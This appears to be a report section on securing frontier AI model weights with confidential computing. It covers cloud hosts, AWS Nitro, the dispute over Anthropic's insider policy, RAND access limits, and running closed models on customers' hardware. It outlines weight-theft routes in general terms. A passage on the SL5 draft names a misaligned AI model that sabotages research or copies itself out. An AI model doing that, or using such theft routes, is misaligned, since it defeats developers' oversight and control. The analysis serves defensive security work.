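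A distilled model can still be dangerous. Anthropic warns that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so it might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons where the original would refuse. A competitor may also find an imitation good enough for most commercial purposes and see little reason to attempt the difficult theft of the weights.

Confidential computing could make distillation harder to detect if a service uses it to hide prompts as well as weights. The developer would still see payments, account details and the volume of traffic, but its staff could no longer compare prompts. An automated detector inside the TEE could compare them and report only suspicious patterns. But to find a distillation campaign spread across thousands of accounts, it would have to combine information from many users, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to keep each user's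 conversations separate and private.

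## Does it protect weights from the cloud company that hosts them?

Confidential computing can stop a cloud company's employees from reading weights through their normal tools, but there is much less evidence that it would stop the company itself. Frontier developers rent much of their computing power, so the cloud operator's staff and systems can reach machines that hold weights. There are four cases to consider:

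- A curious administrator looks around customers' servers with the access that comes with the job.
- An outsider steals an administrator's account and gains the same access.
- A technician with hands on the server attaches a probe or removes a part.
- The company itself takes the weights, because an executive or a government has ordered it to.

The cloud company is the hardest attacker to stop because it can do everything its employees can, and it can also edit the logs, redirect the cameras and rewrite the software that would normally expose a lone thief.

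### What the operator still controls

A TEE hides its memory from the operator, but the operator runs almost everything around it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that even when a cloud company's staff cannot log in to customers' machines, there is still a control plane, a set of management tools that can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure services. Changing a security policy might expose the weights if that policy governs the decryption key. An operator that runs the key management service (KMS) could also decrypt the weights without accessing the TEE.

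The operator also chooses which physical machine runs the program. Attestation shows that a genuine chip has loaded the approved software, but it does not normally show where the chip is. An operator that wanted the weights could run the program on a server in its own laboratory, where engineers had measuring equipment, and the developer's KMS would release the key as usual. OpenAI's 2024 proposal to encrypt weights for particular GPUs would make this harder, because the developer could refuse any chip not on its list. But the developer would still depend on the operator to say which chips were in a guarded building.

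The operator has further influence through the firmware, which it installs and decides when to update. On some confidential virtual machines, it also supplies the code that starts the operating system. The KMS can reject an old or altered version only if the attestation covers that piece of firmware and the developer knows which fingerprint to expect.

A TEE can't prevent the operator from switching it off. An outage doesn't expose the weights, but a developer whose product is down might agree to run the model on ordinary servers for a few days, or set the KMS to accept an older version of the program. Either decision could give an operator that wants the weights a chance to steal them. A developer with several hosts can hold out for longer, but each extra host has its own copy of the weights.

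### Amazon's claim of no operator access

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, makes an unusually strong promise about its own staff, based on the Nitro System, the platform beneath all the virtual servers it has launched since early 2018. Nitro has three main parts. Dedicated cards handle storage, networking and overall control of the server, separately from its main processors and memory. A security chip protects the start-up process and the firmware. A deliberately small hypervisor divides the machine between customers. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the company designed the cards' main chips itself, and they run purpose-built firmware.

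AWS states that "there is no mechanism for any system or person to log in" to a Nitro server, or to access the memory of customers' virtual servers or their encrypted storage. Staff maintaining a server must use a limited set of management commands, none of which can return customers' data. AWS says these limits are technical and that even its most privileged operators cannot bypass them.

The design makes subtle faults harder to diagnose, because AWS engineers can't examine the live machine. If the customer asks for help, the two companies have to reproduce the fault on special debugging hardware outside the production system. A developer would be wise to use a dummy model for this, since the debugging hardware allows the kind of inspection that the production system is built to prevent.

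Nitro's basic protection covers access by Amazon's staff. A developer's own administrators can still log in to the virtual servers they rent, and so can anyone who steals their passwords. AWS sells an additional product, Nitro Enclaves, to address this. The Amazon engineer Liguori describes it in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* as a way for customers to isolate data from their own operators and software. An enclave has its own memory and processor cores, and it can produce an attestation.

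### What NCC Group examined

In late 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of NCC Group's report, assesses seven claims. Four concern access to data: no employee can log in to a host, no management command can reach customers' content there, and no employee can read encrypted storage or encrypted network traffic. The other three are that every management command requires authorization, that AWS logs every use, and that hosts run only tested and signed software from an approved deployment service.

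Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supported all seven claims. They found no emergency procedure for bypassing the restrictions and no other way for an operator to log in. Operators receive digital passes that work only for particular resources and soon expire. Quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect in a given period, so a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

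That comparison makes sense for outages but is less reassuring for model weights. A customer can keep operating after losing a few servers out of thousands, but a thief needs only one complete copy of a model. For weights, the quotas therefore matter much less than the claim that no command can read memory.

For the review, the consultants interviewed several Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and read documents that AWS kept on its own system. They did no hands-on tests and did not examine the implementation of individual components in depth. Their scope excluded the hypervisor, the cards, the cards' firmware and software, and the physical security of the data centres. They wrote that they could not vouch for the accuracy of what AWS had told them or confirm that the real system matched its design.

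Pattern Labs and Anthropic nevertheless cite the review as third-party verification of how AWS restricts its operators. It was a useful independent check of the design, because a design with a hidden administrator login would have failed. But a flaw in the hypervisor's code could still let someone read a customer's memory, even if every document the consultants saw was correct.

Redford and Kuan also argue that the design suits Amazon's interests, because its employees have no business reason to see customers' data. This argument is persuasive for bank or hospital records but weaker for a frontier model, which might be worth billions of dollars to a cloud company that develops its own AI.

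### When the operator builds its own isolation

A Nitro enclave gets its attestation from the Nitro hypervisor, which AWS writes and signs. If AWS released a hypervisor that could read an enclave's memory, that hypervisor could still produce valid attestations. The developer's KMS would receive the expected fingerprint and a genuine signature, and would send the key.

The consultants Redford and Kuan judged that AWS's procedures would prevent even a malicious Nitro developer from adding unauthorized functions, partly because changes must pass several separate checks. But AWS management could change those procedures. The consultants explicitly gave no assurance about later changes to the technology or departures from policy, whether AWS made them voluntarily or under compulsion.

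With a TEE from AMD, Intel or Nvidia, the root of trust belongs to a company other than the cloud operator. The operator still writes the hypervisor, but the chip blocks the hypervisor from accessing the protected memory and signs the attestation itself. To read the weights, the operator would have to find a flaw in the chip, attack it physically or persuade the manufacturer to help.

The advantage of this is that a dishonest operator would need a second company's help or a successful attack on its product. That would be a serious obstacle for an executive at the cloud company, but it might not be for the US government, which could try to compel the operator and the chip maker together because AWS, AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American companies. This does not make the isolation technically stronger. Nitro Enclaves share neither memory nor processor cores with the rest of the customer's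 server, which should prevent some leaks that occur when programs share hardware.

This separation disappears when a developer rents Trainium chips from Amazon or TPUs from Google, because each company designs its own chips. The developer then has to trust one company for the building, the host and the accelerator. Even if a future Trainium or TPU had a complete TEE, its attestations would depend on the company the developer was trying to keep out. At present, a developer that wants the roles separated has to use Nvidia's GPUs with a processor from AMD or Intel.

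### The dispute over Anthropic's policy

In 2025, there was a dispute about whether Anthropic was keeping a security promise, which depended on whether a cloud host could take its model weights. The promise was in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it applies as its models become more dangerous. This version took effect on 14 May 2025 and said that models under the ASL-3 standard would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers covered included "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees". The policy also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard on a partner's servers.

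A footnote to "internal employees" excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who had access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access. According to Anthropic (2026), the previous version of the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company called the change a minor revision.

Later that year, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude too, a writer named Habryka published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Habryka had sent Anthropic an earlier version one or two months before. The argument ran as follows:

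1. The policy covers corporate espionage teams, so it covers any such team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Claude is available in so many of these companies' cloud regions that its weights must be in many ordinary data centres.
3. With a senior executive's approval, a team could get almost unlimited physical access to the servers, for example by altering access logs or redirecting a new installation of Claude to a different machine.
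4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its policy.

For the fourth step, Habryka relied partly on Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs. Most of the measures in that paper were not standard practice in data centres, and Habryka inferred from its tone and timing that Anthropic's hosts fell short of them. Habryka also thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras at these sites, or access logs that the host could not alter.

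Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied in the comments that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka reported that Clinton later gave a brief answer pointing to the May change in the policy. Clinton's colleague Holden also replied in the comments, calling the scenario "out of scope" because the May change had excluded sophisticated insiders.

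Habryka and Holden then disagreed about who counts as an insider. Habryka took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff and perhaps its contractors, and estimated that including employees of cloud companies would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. Holden cited a US government definition of insider threats that seemed to support a broader reading, and doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights. When pressed, he said that he associated sophisticated insiders with authorized access to weights, and that he did not know why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights" instead.

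That clarification weakened Anthropic's defence. A data-centre executive can probably get to the machines but may not be authorized to see the weights. On Holden's reading, such an executive would not be a sophisticated insider, so the exemption would not apply. Holden guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but was not confident. The footnote's position also favours Habryka, because Anthropic attached it to "internal employees", a phrase few readers would apply to another company's staff.

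### Could they, and would they?

Neither side showed whether the weights were actually exposed, because neither produced evidence about the servers that run Claude. Anthropic's paper describes a general reference design, so it cannot show which protections the company's hosts lack. Clinton's assurance included no details that an outsider could check.

One commenter on *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* defended the cloud companies, arguing that a well-built cloud's access controls still protect data from someone standing next to the server. The commenter cited Amazon's claim that its Nitro system allows no operator access, and NCC Group's review of that system. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have long had exploits available to them, and that a "mildly sophisticated" team could read the weights from a typical server.

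The review does not support the commenter on this point, because Redford and Kuan excluded the security of Nitro's cards and start-up process against a physical attacker, or left it to another study. Nitro may well resist such an attacker.

Other defenders of Anthropic argued that it did not need to treat its hosts as enemies, because contracts, audits, guarded buildings and existing TEEs might together reduce the risk enough, especially at companies that already run top-secret systems for the US government. They complained that critics had not described a specific attack on these combined defences. The critics did describe a general method, walking up to a server and reading the weights from its memory or the connections to it, but they did not demonstrate it on a server like those that run Claude. The defenders assumed that Claude's weights were inside a TEE with tightly controlled keys,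 which Anthropic has not publicly confirmed.

These ordinary safeguards are most useful against people acting without the company's approval. Guards can stop a technician from bringing in equipment, and an auditor can notice a missing log. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that AWS promises in Nitro's service terms that its operators have no access, so a customer could sue if AWS broke that promise. But senior managers who wanted the weights would control the guards and logs, and a lawsuit could not make a stolen model secret again.

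The participants also disagreed about whether a cloud company would try to steal the weights. Holden doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners. In reply, Habryka quoted a Twitter exchange in which Max Hodak argued that the theft would almost certainly be a felony, that executives could go to prison, and that the damage to Microsoft would far exceed any gain. Habryka replied that Volkswagen had committed emissions fraud with less to gain. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

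Habryka also imagined conditions under which the theft might pay. Suppose 30% of a company's share price depends on having the best model, and stolen weights would raise its chance of having it by ten percentage points. The expected gain is then:

0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of the company's value

If the chance of discovery is 10%, the company would break even when discovery cost it 30% of its value, because 10% of 30% is also 3%. A scandal that drove away cloud customers could easily cost more than that, and the calculation leaves out the risk of prison. On these figures, the theft is not worth the risk for most executives. It becomes more attractive if they expect to hide it, which is easier when the company controls the evidence.

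Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the rewritten policy still commits the company to at least ASL-3 protections, including security controls, for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Holden had said he would push for clearer or revised wording on insiders in the next version. Anthropic's public summaries of the changes up to May 2026 do not mention a new definition of the term.

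By August 2026, Anthropic had acknowledged that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet stop sophisticated insiders. If it still counts executives at its cloud hosts as sophisticated insiders, it has in effect accepted Habryka's view of the danger, though it rejects the charge that it broke a promise.

### How far the evidence goes in each case

The evidence of protection is strongest against a curious administrator at the cloud company. NCC Group found no command in the design of AWS's servers that would let an administrator read a customer's memory, even on virtual servers without an enclave. A TEE from a separate chip maker adds a hardware barrier. It is still uncertain whether AWS's implementation matches the design. NCC Group's findings also apply only to AWS, so a developer needs separate evidence for Google and Microsoft.

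A stolen account at the cloud company should be nearly as harmless, because the thief gets only the administrator's powers. But a capable intruder would go beyond the official commands, and the account might help them look for a flaw in the hypervisor, which NCC Group did not assess. A TEE that shuts out the hypervisor would then be valuable. An account stolen from the developer is more dangerous, since it may come with permission to log in to the model's servers or change the rules for releasing the key.

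The evidence does not show that a technician would fail. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes strict control of physical access at each data centre's perimeter and entrance, but a technician has permission to enter. The technician would still have to find the right machine, bring in equipment and use it unnoticed. The difficulty of attacking the chip would then depend on the hardware. An accelerator without memory encryption holds the weights in plaintext in its memory, and Jang classified Trainium and Google's TPUs as accelerators of this kind.

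No public evidence shows that confidential computing would stop the host from stealing the weights. A developer can make theft harder by running its own key management service, accepting only listed chips and choosing hardware whose root of trust belongs to someone other than the host. The host would then have to defeat the chip's protections, but it controls the building and could take as long as it liked. The risk of prosecution and of losing customers could also deter the host, but a government that secretly ordered the theft could protect it from both.

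## Can it keep a developer's own staff from reading the weights?

Confidential computing can stop most of a developer's employees from reading the weights of a finished model while it serves customers. It can't shut out the people who control the serving program and its keys, and it is much harder to apply to the research that produces and improves the model.

### Why employees are a leading concern

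A cloud company's administrators have no business reason to look at a customer's weights, but the developer gives some of its own employees access so they can train the model, repair it and study how it works. An outsider who steals one of these employees' logins gets the same access. RAND points out that reducing the risk from insiders therefore also reduces the risk from attackers who pose as them.

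The experts RAND consulted disagreed about many kinds of attack, but they generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk. They gave an OC3 attacker, such as a crime syndicate, a 60–80% chance of getting closer to the weights by bribing an employee, and the same chance by extortion. For the top-priority operations of the most capable states, they put both figures above 80%. They thought getting a spy hired was harder, with at most a 20% chance for OC3 attackers, 40–60% for standard state operations, and more than 80% for top-priority ones. These estimates are for an average technology company with basic security, so a frontier developer should do better.

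Colleagues often fail to spot a thief. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking data from their workplaces. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, so apparently nobody had in most cases. The study leaves out thieves who were never caught.

RAND did not include insiders among the attackers that SL2 should stop, but warned that insiders are one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 in May 2025.

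### RAND's limits on access

At SL3, RAND wants even authorized staff to use the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult. It describes three kinds of interface and would limit how many people may use the more powerful ones or make full copies.

| Access | What it allows | Who may have it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed functions | Running or fine-tuning the model through functions that the security team has checked | Trusted researchers; the public may use inference indirectly |
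| Limited output | Running any code on the weights, with a cap on the data that comes out | 100 people |
| Isolated network | Working freely with the weights on machines that have no outside connections | 50 people |
| Copying | Making authorized full copies, for example for a new data centre | 20 people |

For fine-tuning, RAND suggests two reviewed functions. A researcher sends data to the first and receives the results of the model's final layer. The researcher then works out how those results should change and sends this to the second function, which returns the corresponding changes for the input. The researcher never sees the weights in between.

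The cap on output protects the weights less when more people have access. RAND gives the example of a one-gigabyte monthly quota for each researcher. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need 1,000 months to copy out a one-terabyte model, but an intruder who controlled 100 researchers' accounts would need ten months. RAND also warns that part of a model might be enough for a thief, which would shorten both times.

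The isolated network gives researchers the most freedom. It relies on guards to keep storage devices from entering or leaving the room, and on people being unable to carry much data in their heads or on paper. RAND expects this setup to be expensive and hard to scale. Staff need approval from several people each time they copy the full weights, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. All staff must renew their access permissions periodically.

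RAND gives no calculation for the limits of 100, 50 and 20, and its experts disagreed about whether such cuts made sense. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company drastically reduced the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces can reduce the conflict between security and productivity. A hundred people who can extract only a little data may well be less dangerous than ten who can copy all the weights.

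### From reading the weights to changing the code

With a TEE, engineers can restart crashed servers or investigate slow responses without being able to read the weights. The protection then depends on who can change the approved program or make the key management service (KMS) accept a different one.

An engineer who writes or signs the program could hide a function in it that leaks the weights a little at a time, and the program would still pass attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who takes over an engineer's workstation could also slip malicious code into the program as the engineer writes it. The code would look to reviewers like a trusted colleague's work.

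Editing the key policy is quicker because it requires no malicious program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an outsider could gain the ability to edit it by tricking or recruiting an employee who has that ability, hacking the employee's workstation, or finding a leaked access token.

The people who build the program and approve the result have a similar power. Unless someone else repeats the build independently, these people could add code that the reviewers never saw. Engineers often create build machines from a saved template, and malware in that template could affect every program built on those machines.

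People who handle the weights before encryption have the simplest way to read them. An engineer who exports the finished model from the training cluster can copy the plaintext file before the TEE protects it.

RAND's other staff controls address these powers to different degrees. The verdicts in this table are an interpretation, because RAND did not assess the controls this way.

| Remaining power | Approval by two people | A delay for review | Keys that nobody can recover |
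|---|---|---|---|
| Signing code | Helps if the second person understands the change | Gives others time to spot a malicious change | No help, because approved code may use the key |
| Editing the key policy | Stops an administrator acting alone | Gives others time to block the edit | Helps most if the key exists only inside the TEE, because no outside policy can release it |
| Approving builds | Helps if the second person repeats the build | Gives time for that second build | No help, because the KMS or TEE trusts the approved build |
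| Handling plaintext weights | Helps if both people must be present | Little help, because a copy can't be undone | No help, because the thief doesn't need a key |

Two-person approval works only if nobody can get around it. RAND warns about systems that let an engineer force a change through, or edit the files directly instead of through the normal tools. An intruder who controls two employees' computers could also propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. At SL4, RAND therefore wants at least 24 hours between the proposal and its approval, so that others can see the change and block it. It also wants hardware to prevent anyone from editing the activity logs, for example by sending them over a one-way connection to a separate network.

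A delay can be a problem when engineers find a serious bug and need the KMS to reject the old program immediately. A developer could solve this by delaying only changes that grant access and letting staff withdraw access at once.

RAND wants keys to be irrecoverable at SL5, which removes the emergency access that a dishonest administrator or a persuasive caller might exploit. But irrecoverable keys also give the company a strong reason to keep a spare copy of the model, and the people who look after that copy become targets.

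These controls are weakest against senior staff, who might pressure both approvers. At SL4, RAND wants the security team to have real power to refuse requests from leadership. It also wants employees to know whom to contact outside the company, such as the FBI, if they suspect a senior official.

### Why research is harder to protect

Inference suits a TEE because the program performs the same task repeatedly, so reviewers can examine it once and approve it for thousands of servers. Research code is a worse fit because it changes constantly, and researchers often decide what to try next only after seeing the last result.

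Training repeatedly changes the weights, and when a run goes wrong, engineers may need to pause it and inspect them to find out why. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its answers, which can involve examining individual weights and recording large amounts of the model's internal activity. RAND's SL4 condition that a TEE may output only the model's response would rule out most of this work.

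Researchers could keep using their current tools, which expose the weights in full, but only by working in a guarded room on an isolated network. Otherwise, someone would have to rewrite the tools to use narrower interfaces, and reviewers would have to check that no combination of permitted measurements revealed the weights.

Even the special weight modules that RAND proposed for SL5 would support only limited fine-tuning. RAND left open several questions about them, including how to prevent users from calculating the weights from the results of fine-tuning, and whether to allow weights to be synchronized between modules during training.

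### Two ways to protect weights from the start

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest protecting weights before inference begins by either securing the training servers and then destroying the plaintext, or training inside a TEE.

"Best-effort" training on secured servers lets researchers keep their current chips and tools. However, the weights are exposed throughout training, which may take months, and destroying the original does not remove any copy that someone has already made. The developer also has to find and delete every checkpoint. If researchers later want to study or fine-tune the model with their usual tools, someone has to decrypt it again.

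If the developer trained the model inside a TEE, no employee would have a plaintext file to steal, but such a system would be difficult to build. It would have to protect a very large number of accelerators and the traffic between them. A TEE also disables debugging tools by design, so engineers could not freely inspect a failing training run. They would have to decide in advance which measurements the program should report, and get a new version approved whenever they needed another measurement.

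Training in a TEE also would not stop an engineer who can sign code from approving a malicious training program that leaks the weights. But the developer would have to watch only a small number of code changes instead of everyone with access to the training cluster.

A developer could combine the two approaches by training on hardened servers now and moving later stages, such as fine-tuning, into TEEs as suitable tools become available. The weights would still exist in plaintext for a time, but fewer people would handle the finished model.

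### The SL5 draft's weight enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard would confine training, fine-tuning and interpretability work on the most sensitive models to Weight Enclaves, which run only tested and signed code. A Weight Enclave is a whole network of machines, much larger than the enclave on a single server, and it has a physical limit on how much data can leave.

Researchers are not allowed to code interactively in the enclaves, so they do their everyday work on a wider network, which is also cut off from the outside world but has looser rules. There they can use less dangerous models and run code in confined environments without full human review.

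An interpretability researcher might therefore use the wider network to write an experiment and try it on a weaker model. Other staff would then test the code, sign it and run it on the protected model, and the researcher would receive a summary of the results. This could work well for a planned experiment but would be frustrating for exploratory research, in which a scientist might normally try dozens of small changes in an afternoon.

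Keeping each enclave in one building also makes it harder to train a model across several data centres. If the data exceeds the outbound limit, staff have to carry it between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training might be impossible under this rule, and list this among the draft's main open questions.

The draft divides staff into five sensitivity levels. Two authorized people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian from the highest level. The company can enforce this technically by splitting a secret between them, so that neither can act alone. Only custodians may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. The company would rescreen custodians every 13 months and staff at the lowest level every 18 months.

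Thiergart and colleagues accept that a private company cannot investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can, and that developers may need government help. They also ask whether the monitoring they want is feasible in places with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. Their draft treats a misaligned AI model, which might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, as a distinct kind of insider, but does not yet include measures specific to this threat.

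### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI have described controls on staff access that resemble parts of RAND's SL3 list. These controls rely mainly on permissions, approvals and monitoring, and neither company mentions TEEs in describing them.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections required a second person to approve access to weights and tightened the procedures for changing systems. An insider could use a system change to get around the access rules. Anthropic described many of these controls as established practice at other security-conscious organisations. It has since reduced the number of accounts with standing access, but still does not expect to stop sophisticated insiders.

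OpenAI has published more about how its approvals work. In 2024, it described AccessManager, an internal service that sends requests for access to the people authorized to decide on them. The service uses GPT-4 to suggest narrower permissions when an employee might otherwise ask for broad ones, and people check the suggestions. More than one person must also approve code before it becomes part of the research infrastructure. However, OpenAI wrote that research sometimes requires exceptions to its controls, and that it compensates with other safeguards. An insider who wanted the weights would have good reason to look for one of these exceptions.

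OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, an undated document about the company's legal obligations, lists multi-party approval and detailed logs among its protections for unreleased weights. Only authorized staff can use interfaces to the model's parameters, and OpenAI limits their rate of use. It also screens employees and contractors and monitors for unusual activity. The list includes encryption at rest and in transit but not in use, although OpenAI says it is not exhaustive. The framework does not give the number of people with access, so outsiders can't compare it with RAND's limits.

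OpenAI's more recent changes show how disruptive it can be to secure a research environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes measures the company took after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and after early signs that Astra, OpenAI's forthcoming model, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI isolated programs that run model-written code, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced standing privileges in its research clusters.

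These measures were mainly a response to the risk from models, but some also limit what a dishonest employee or an intruder can do. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August 2026, many of Astra's research workloads were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure environments. The SL5 draft would require that researchers run only signed code on the weights. OpenAI did not announce such a rule, which would probably slow research further.

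## Can closed weights be served safely from a customer's or foreign partner's hardware?

Some customers want to run a developer's closed model on their own machines. Confidential computing lets the developer deliver encrypted weights and stop the customer's administrators from reading them through software. Google uses Nvidia chips for this purpose, but Nvidia does not claim to protect against physical attacks, which a customer with the server in its own building is well placed to attempt.

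### Why developers consider it

A customer that uses a model through the developer's API has to send its data to the developer. Some banks, hospitals and government departments refuse to do this or are legally forbidden to. They can run an open-weight model themselves, but the most capable models are closed. Nvidia's *Introduction* to its design for such customers presents confidential computing as a way to protect both the developer's model and the customer's data. It adds that heavy users would depend less on metered API access and could predict their costs better.

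Some countries also want data to stay within their borders. In VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Dave Driggers pointed to smaller countries that data can't leave and where Google has no data centre. Driggers is chief executive of Cirrascale, an American cloud company that sells servers that run Google's Gemini in such places.

US policy encourages this trade. Jang explains that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes exporting the whole American "AI technology stack" to allied countries. Executive Order 14320 asks companies to propose packages that include chips, data centres, models, applications and measures to secure the models. When the Commerce Department asked for comments on the programme in October 2025, Jang replied that confidential computing in accelerators was relevant to three of its questions: how to evaluate the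 components, what matters for national security, and which technical standards to promote abroad.

Jang expects American cloud companies to operate many of these data centres. That is safer than handing the machines to the customer, but local employees and the host country's government could still threaten the weights.

### Why this is the hardest setting

Unlike a dishonest technician at a cloud company, a customer can move the server into a laboratory, work on it for months, and buy another if the first attempt destroys it. The customer also employs the guards and owns the cameras. An intelligence agency that steals the weights has no cloud business to lose if someone discovers the theft.

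The developer can't rely on the customer's honesty either. A foreign government could order a local company to cooperate, or recruit one of its technicians without the company's knowledge. A country that was an ally when it bought the system might be a rival a few years later.

The developer also can no longer see how customers use the model. Anthropic's checks for distillation, for example, depend on seeing its customers' traffic. A customer who runs the model on its own premises and keeps its prompts hidden from the developer can collect answers for training a copycat model as fast as the hardware produces them.

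### Nvidia's reference architecture

Nvidia has published a detailed design for running proprietary models on customers' machines, which Nvidia last updated in June 2026. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine with one or more Nvidia GPUs. The developer builds the guest image, which contains the virtual machine's operating system and the inference program, and delivers it with the encrypted weights. The customer, or a contractor, runs the physical server. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* divides control as follows:

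| Component | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Guest image | The developer builds and signs it |
| Decryption keys | The developer sets the conditions, and a "key-release authority" enforces them |
| Attestation | The key-release authority keeps the expected fingerprints and the record of releases |
| Server, firmware, network and power | The platform operator |
| Prompts, answers and logs | The customer |

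The division keeps the developer out of the customer's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs, which is much of its appeal to customers. But the developer may therefore never see the records that could reveal an attempted theft.

Safety depends largely on who runs the key-release authority. In Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer loads its keys and policy into a key management service (KMS) on the customer's premises. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* describes a version that uses software from the security company Fortanix, in which the developer controls the key policy and the customer controls the infrastructure. Fortanix can provide the KMS as an online service or install it on site, and the parties specify who owns each part for each deployment. If the customer's staff administer the KMS, the developer has to trust the same people it wants to keep away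 from the weights.

According to Nvidia, the design should stop a server administrator from reading the virtual machine's memory, copying plaintext weights from a disk, finding the keys where virtual machines usually store secrets, or attaching ordinary debugging tools. It should also stop people who run the hypervisor, storage, network or data centre from doing these things, as long as they use only normal platform controls.

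Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* describes tests of these protections to run before the developer sends real weights. Testers change the disk image or the number of virtual processors and confirm that the KMS does not release the key. They also turn off the GPU's confidential mode, and try to log in remotely and dump the virtual machine's memory. These tests can catch a badly configured server, but they don't measure how well the chips withstand someone who takes them apart.

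### What Nvidia excludes

Nvidia's threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels, the methods a customer has the best opportunity to use. It also excludes vulnerable inference code, a malicious guest image from the developer, an application that logs customers' data, and a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service.

Other Nvidia documents are more reassuring. Nvidia's *Conclusion* describes the model as protected from the infrastructure, the data owner and the platform operator. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, which describes a related container-based design, identifies theft by the infrastructure's owner as the biggest risk for model providers. Its list of unprotected areas includes software flaws, outages and network security but omits physical attacks. Given the exclusions in the threat model, Nvidia claims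 only that the design protects weights from an owner who attacks through software.

The design therefore fails RAND's SL4 condition on physical attacks. It also fails the one on keys, because the KMS is outside the TEE.

Developers can't fully check Nvidia's protections. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 security analysis of Nvidia's GPU confidential computing, found that most of the system's components are closed, either built into the GPU or available only as compiled programs. Nvidia's patents describe them in abstract legal language. A customer with a laboratory could study the chips at length and might find a flaw that the developer didn't know to look for.

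The design also needs more engineering than Nvidia's marketing suggests. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection "with a few keystrokes" and without code changes. According to Nvidia's *Limitations and Open Questions*, the developer has to build, harden, sign and update an entire operating system image, and the operator has to write its own software to coordinate many virtual machines. Nvidia and Fortanix also validated the design on hardware that is small by frontier standards. Each server has eight GPUs with about 816 GB of usable memory in total, roughly half the size of Kimi K3's weights.

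Other companies are working on the rules for releasing keys. In September 2026, Nvidia partner OPAQUE published an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest, which ties weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic attestation evidence and no real chips.

### Gemini on customers' premises

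Google has gone furthest in letting customers run a closed model on their own premises. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* (2025) called Gemini the first proprietary frontier model available this way, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer this for their latest models. Google's air-gapped version, which has no connection to the internet, became generally available in August 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. It uses Nvidia GPUs and supports confidential computing on both CPUs and GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). SC Media lists three Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecommunications company KDDI among the early adopters.

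A second version stays connected to Google. The customer buys a Dell server with an exact set of parts, including eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, and a Google technician visits to install the software. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* makes Google responsible for the software and the customer for the hardware. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* states that Google uses confidential virtual machines and attestation to protect model weights.

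However, Google Cloud lists only one model for this server, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The server's GPUs have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, so a much larger model might not fit. Offering only this model limits the damage from a theft, since a thief would get a small model from 2025.

The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100, whose memory holds weights unencrypted while the model runs. Jang notes that the H100 protects this memory with access controls instead. These controls can block requests from the host's software, but they don't hide the data from someone who can read the memory directly.

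Cirrascale's version of Gemini, announced in April 2026, can run in Cirrascale's data centres or the customer's, with or without a connection. Driggers told VentureBeat that it was "full blown Gemini" and that Google would not own the hardware. The weights stay in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If someone violates the machine's confidential computing protections, the machine shuts down and records a marker, and the customer has to send it back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Customers who never allow a connection get a replacement server when they want a new version of the model.

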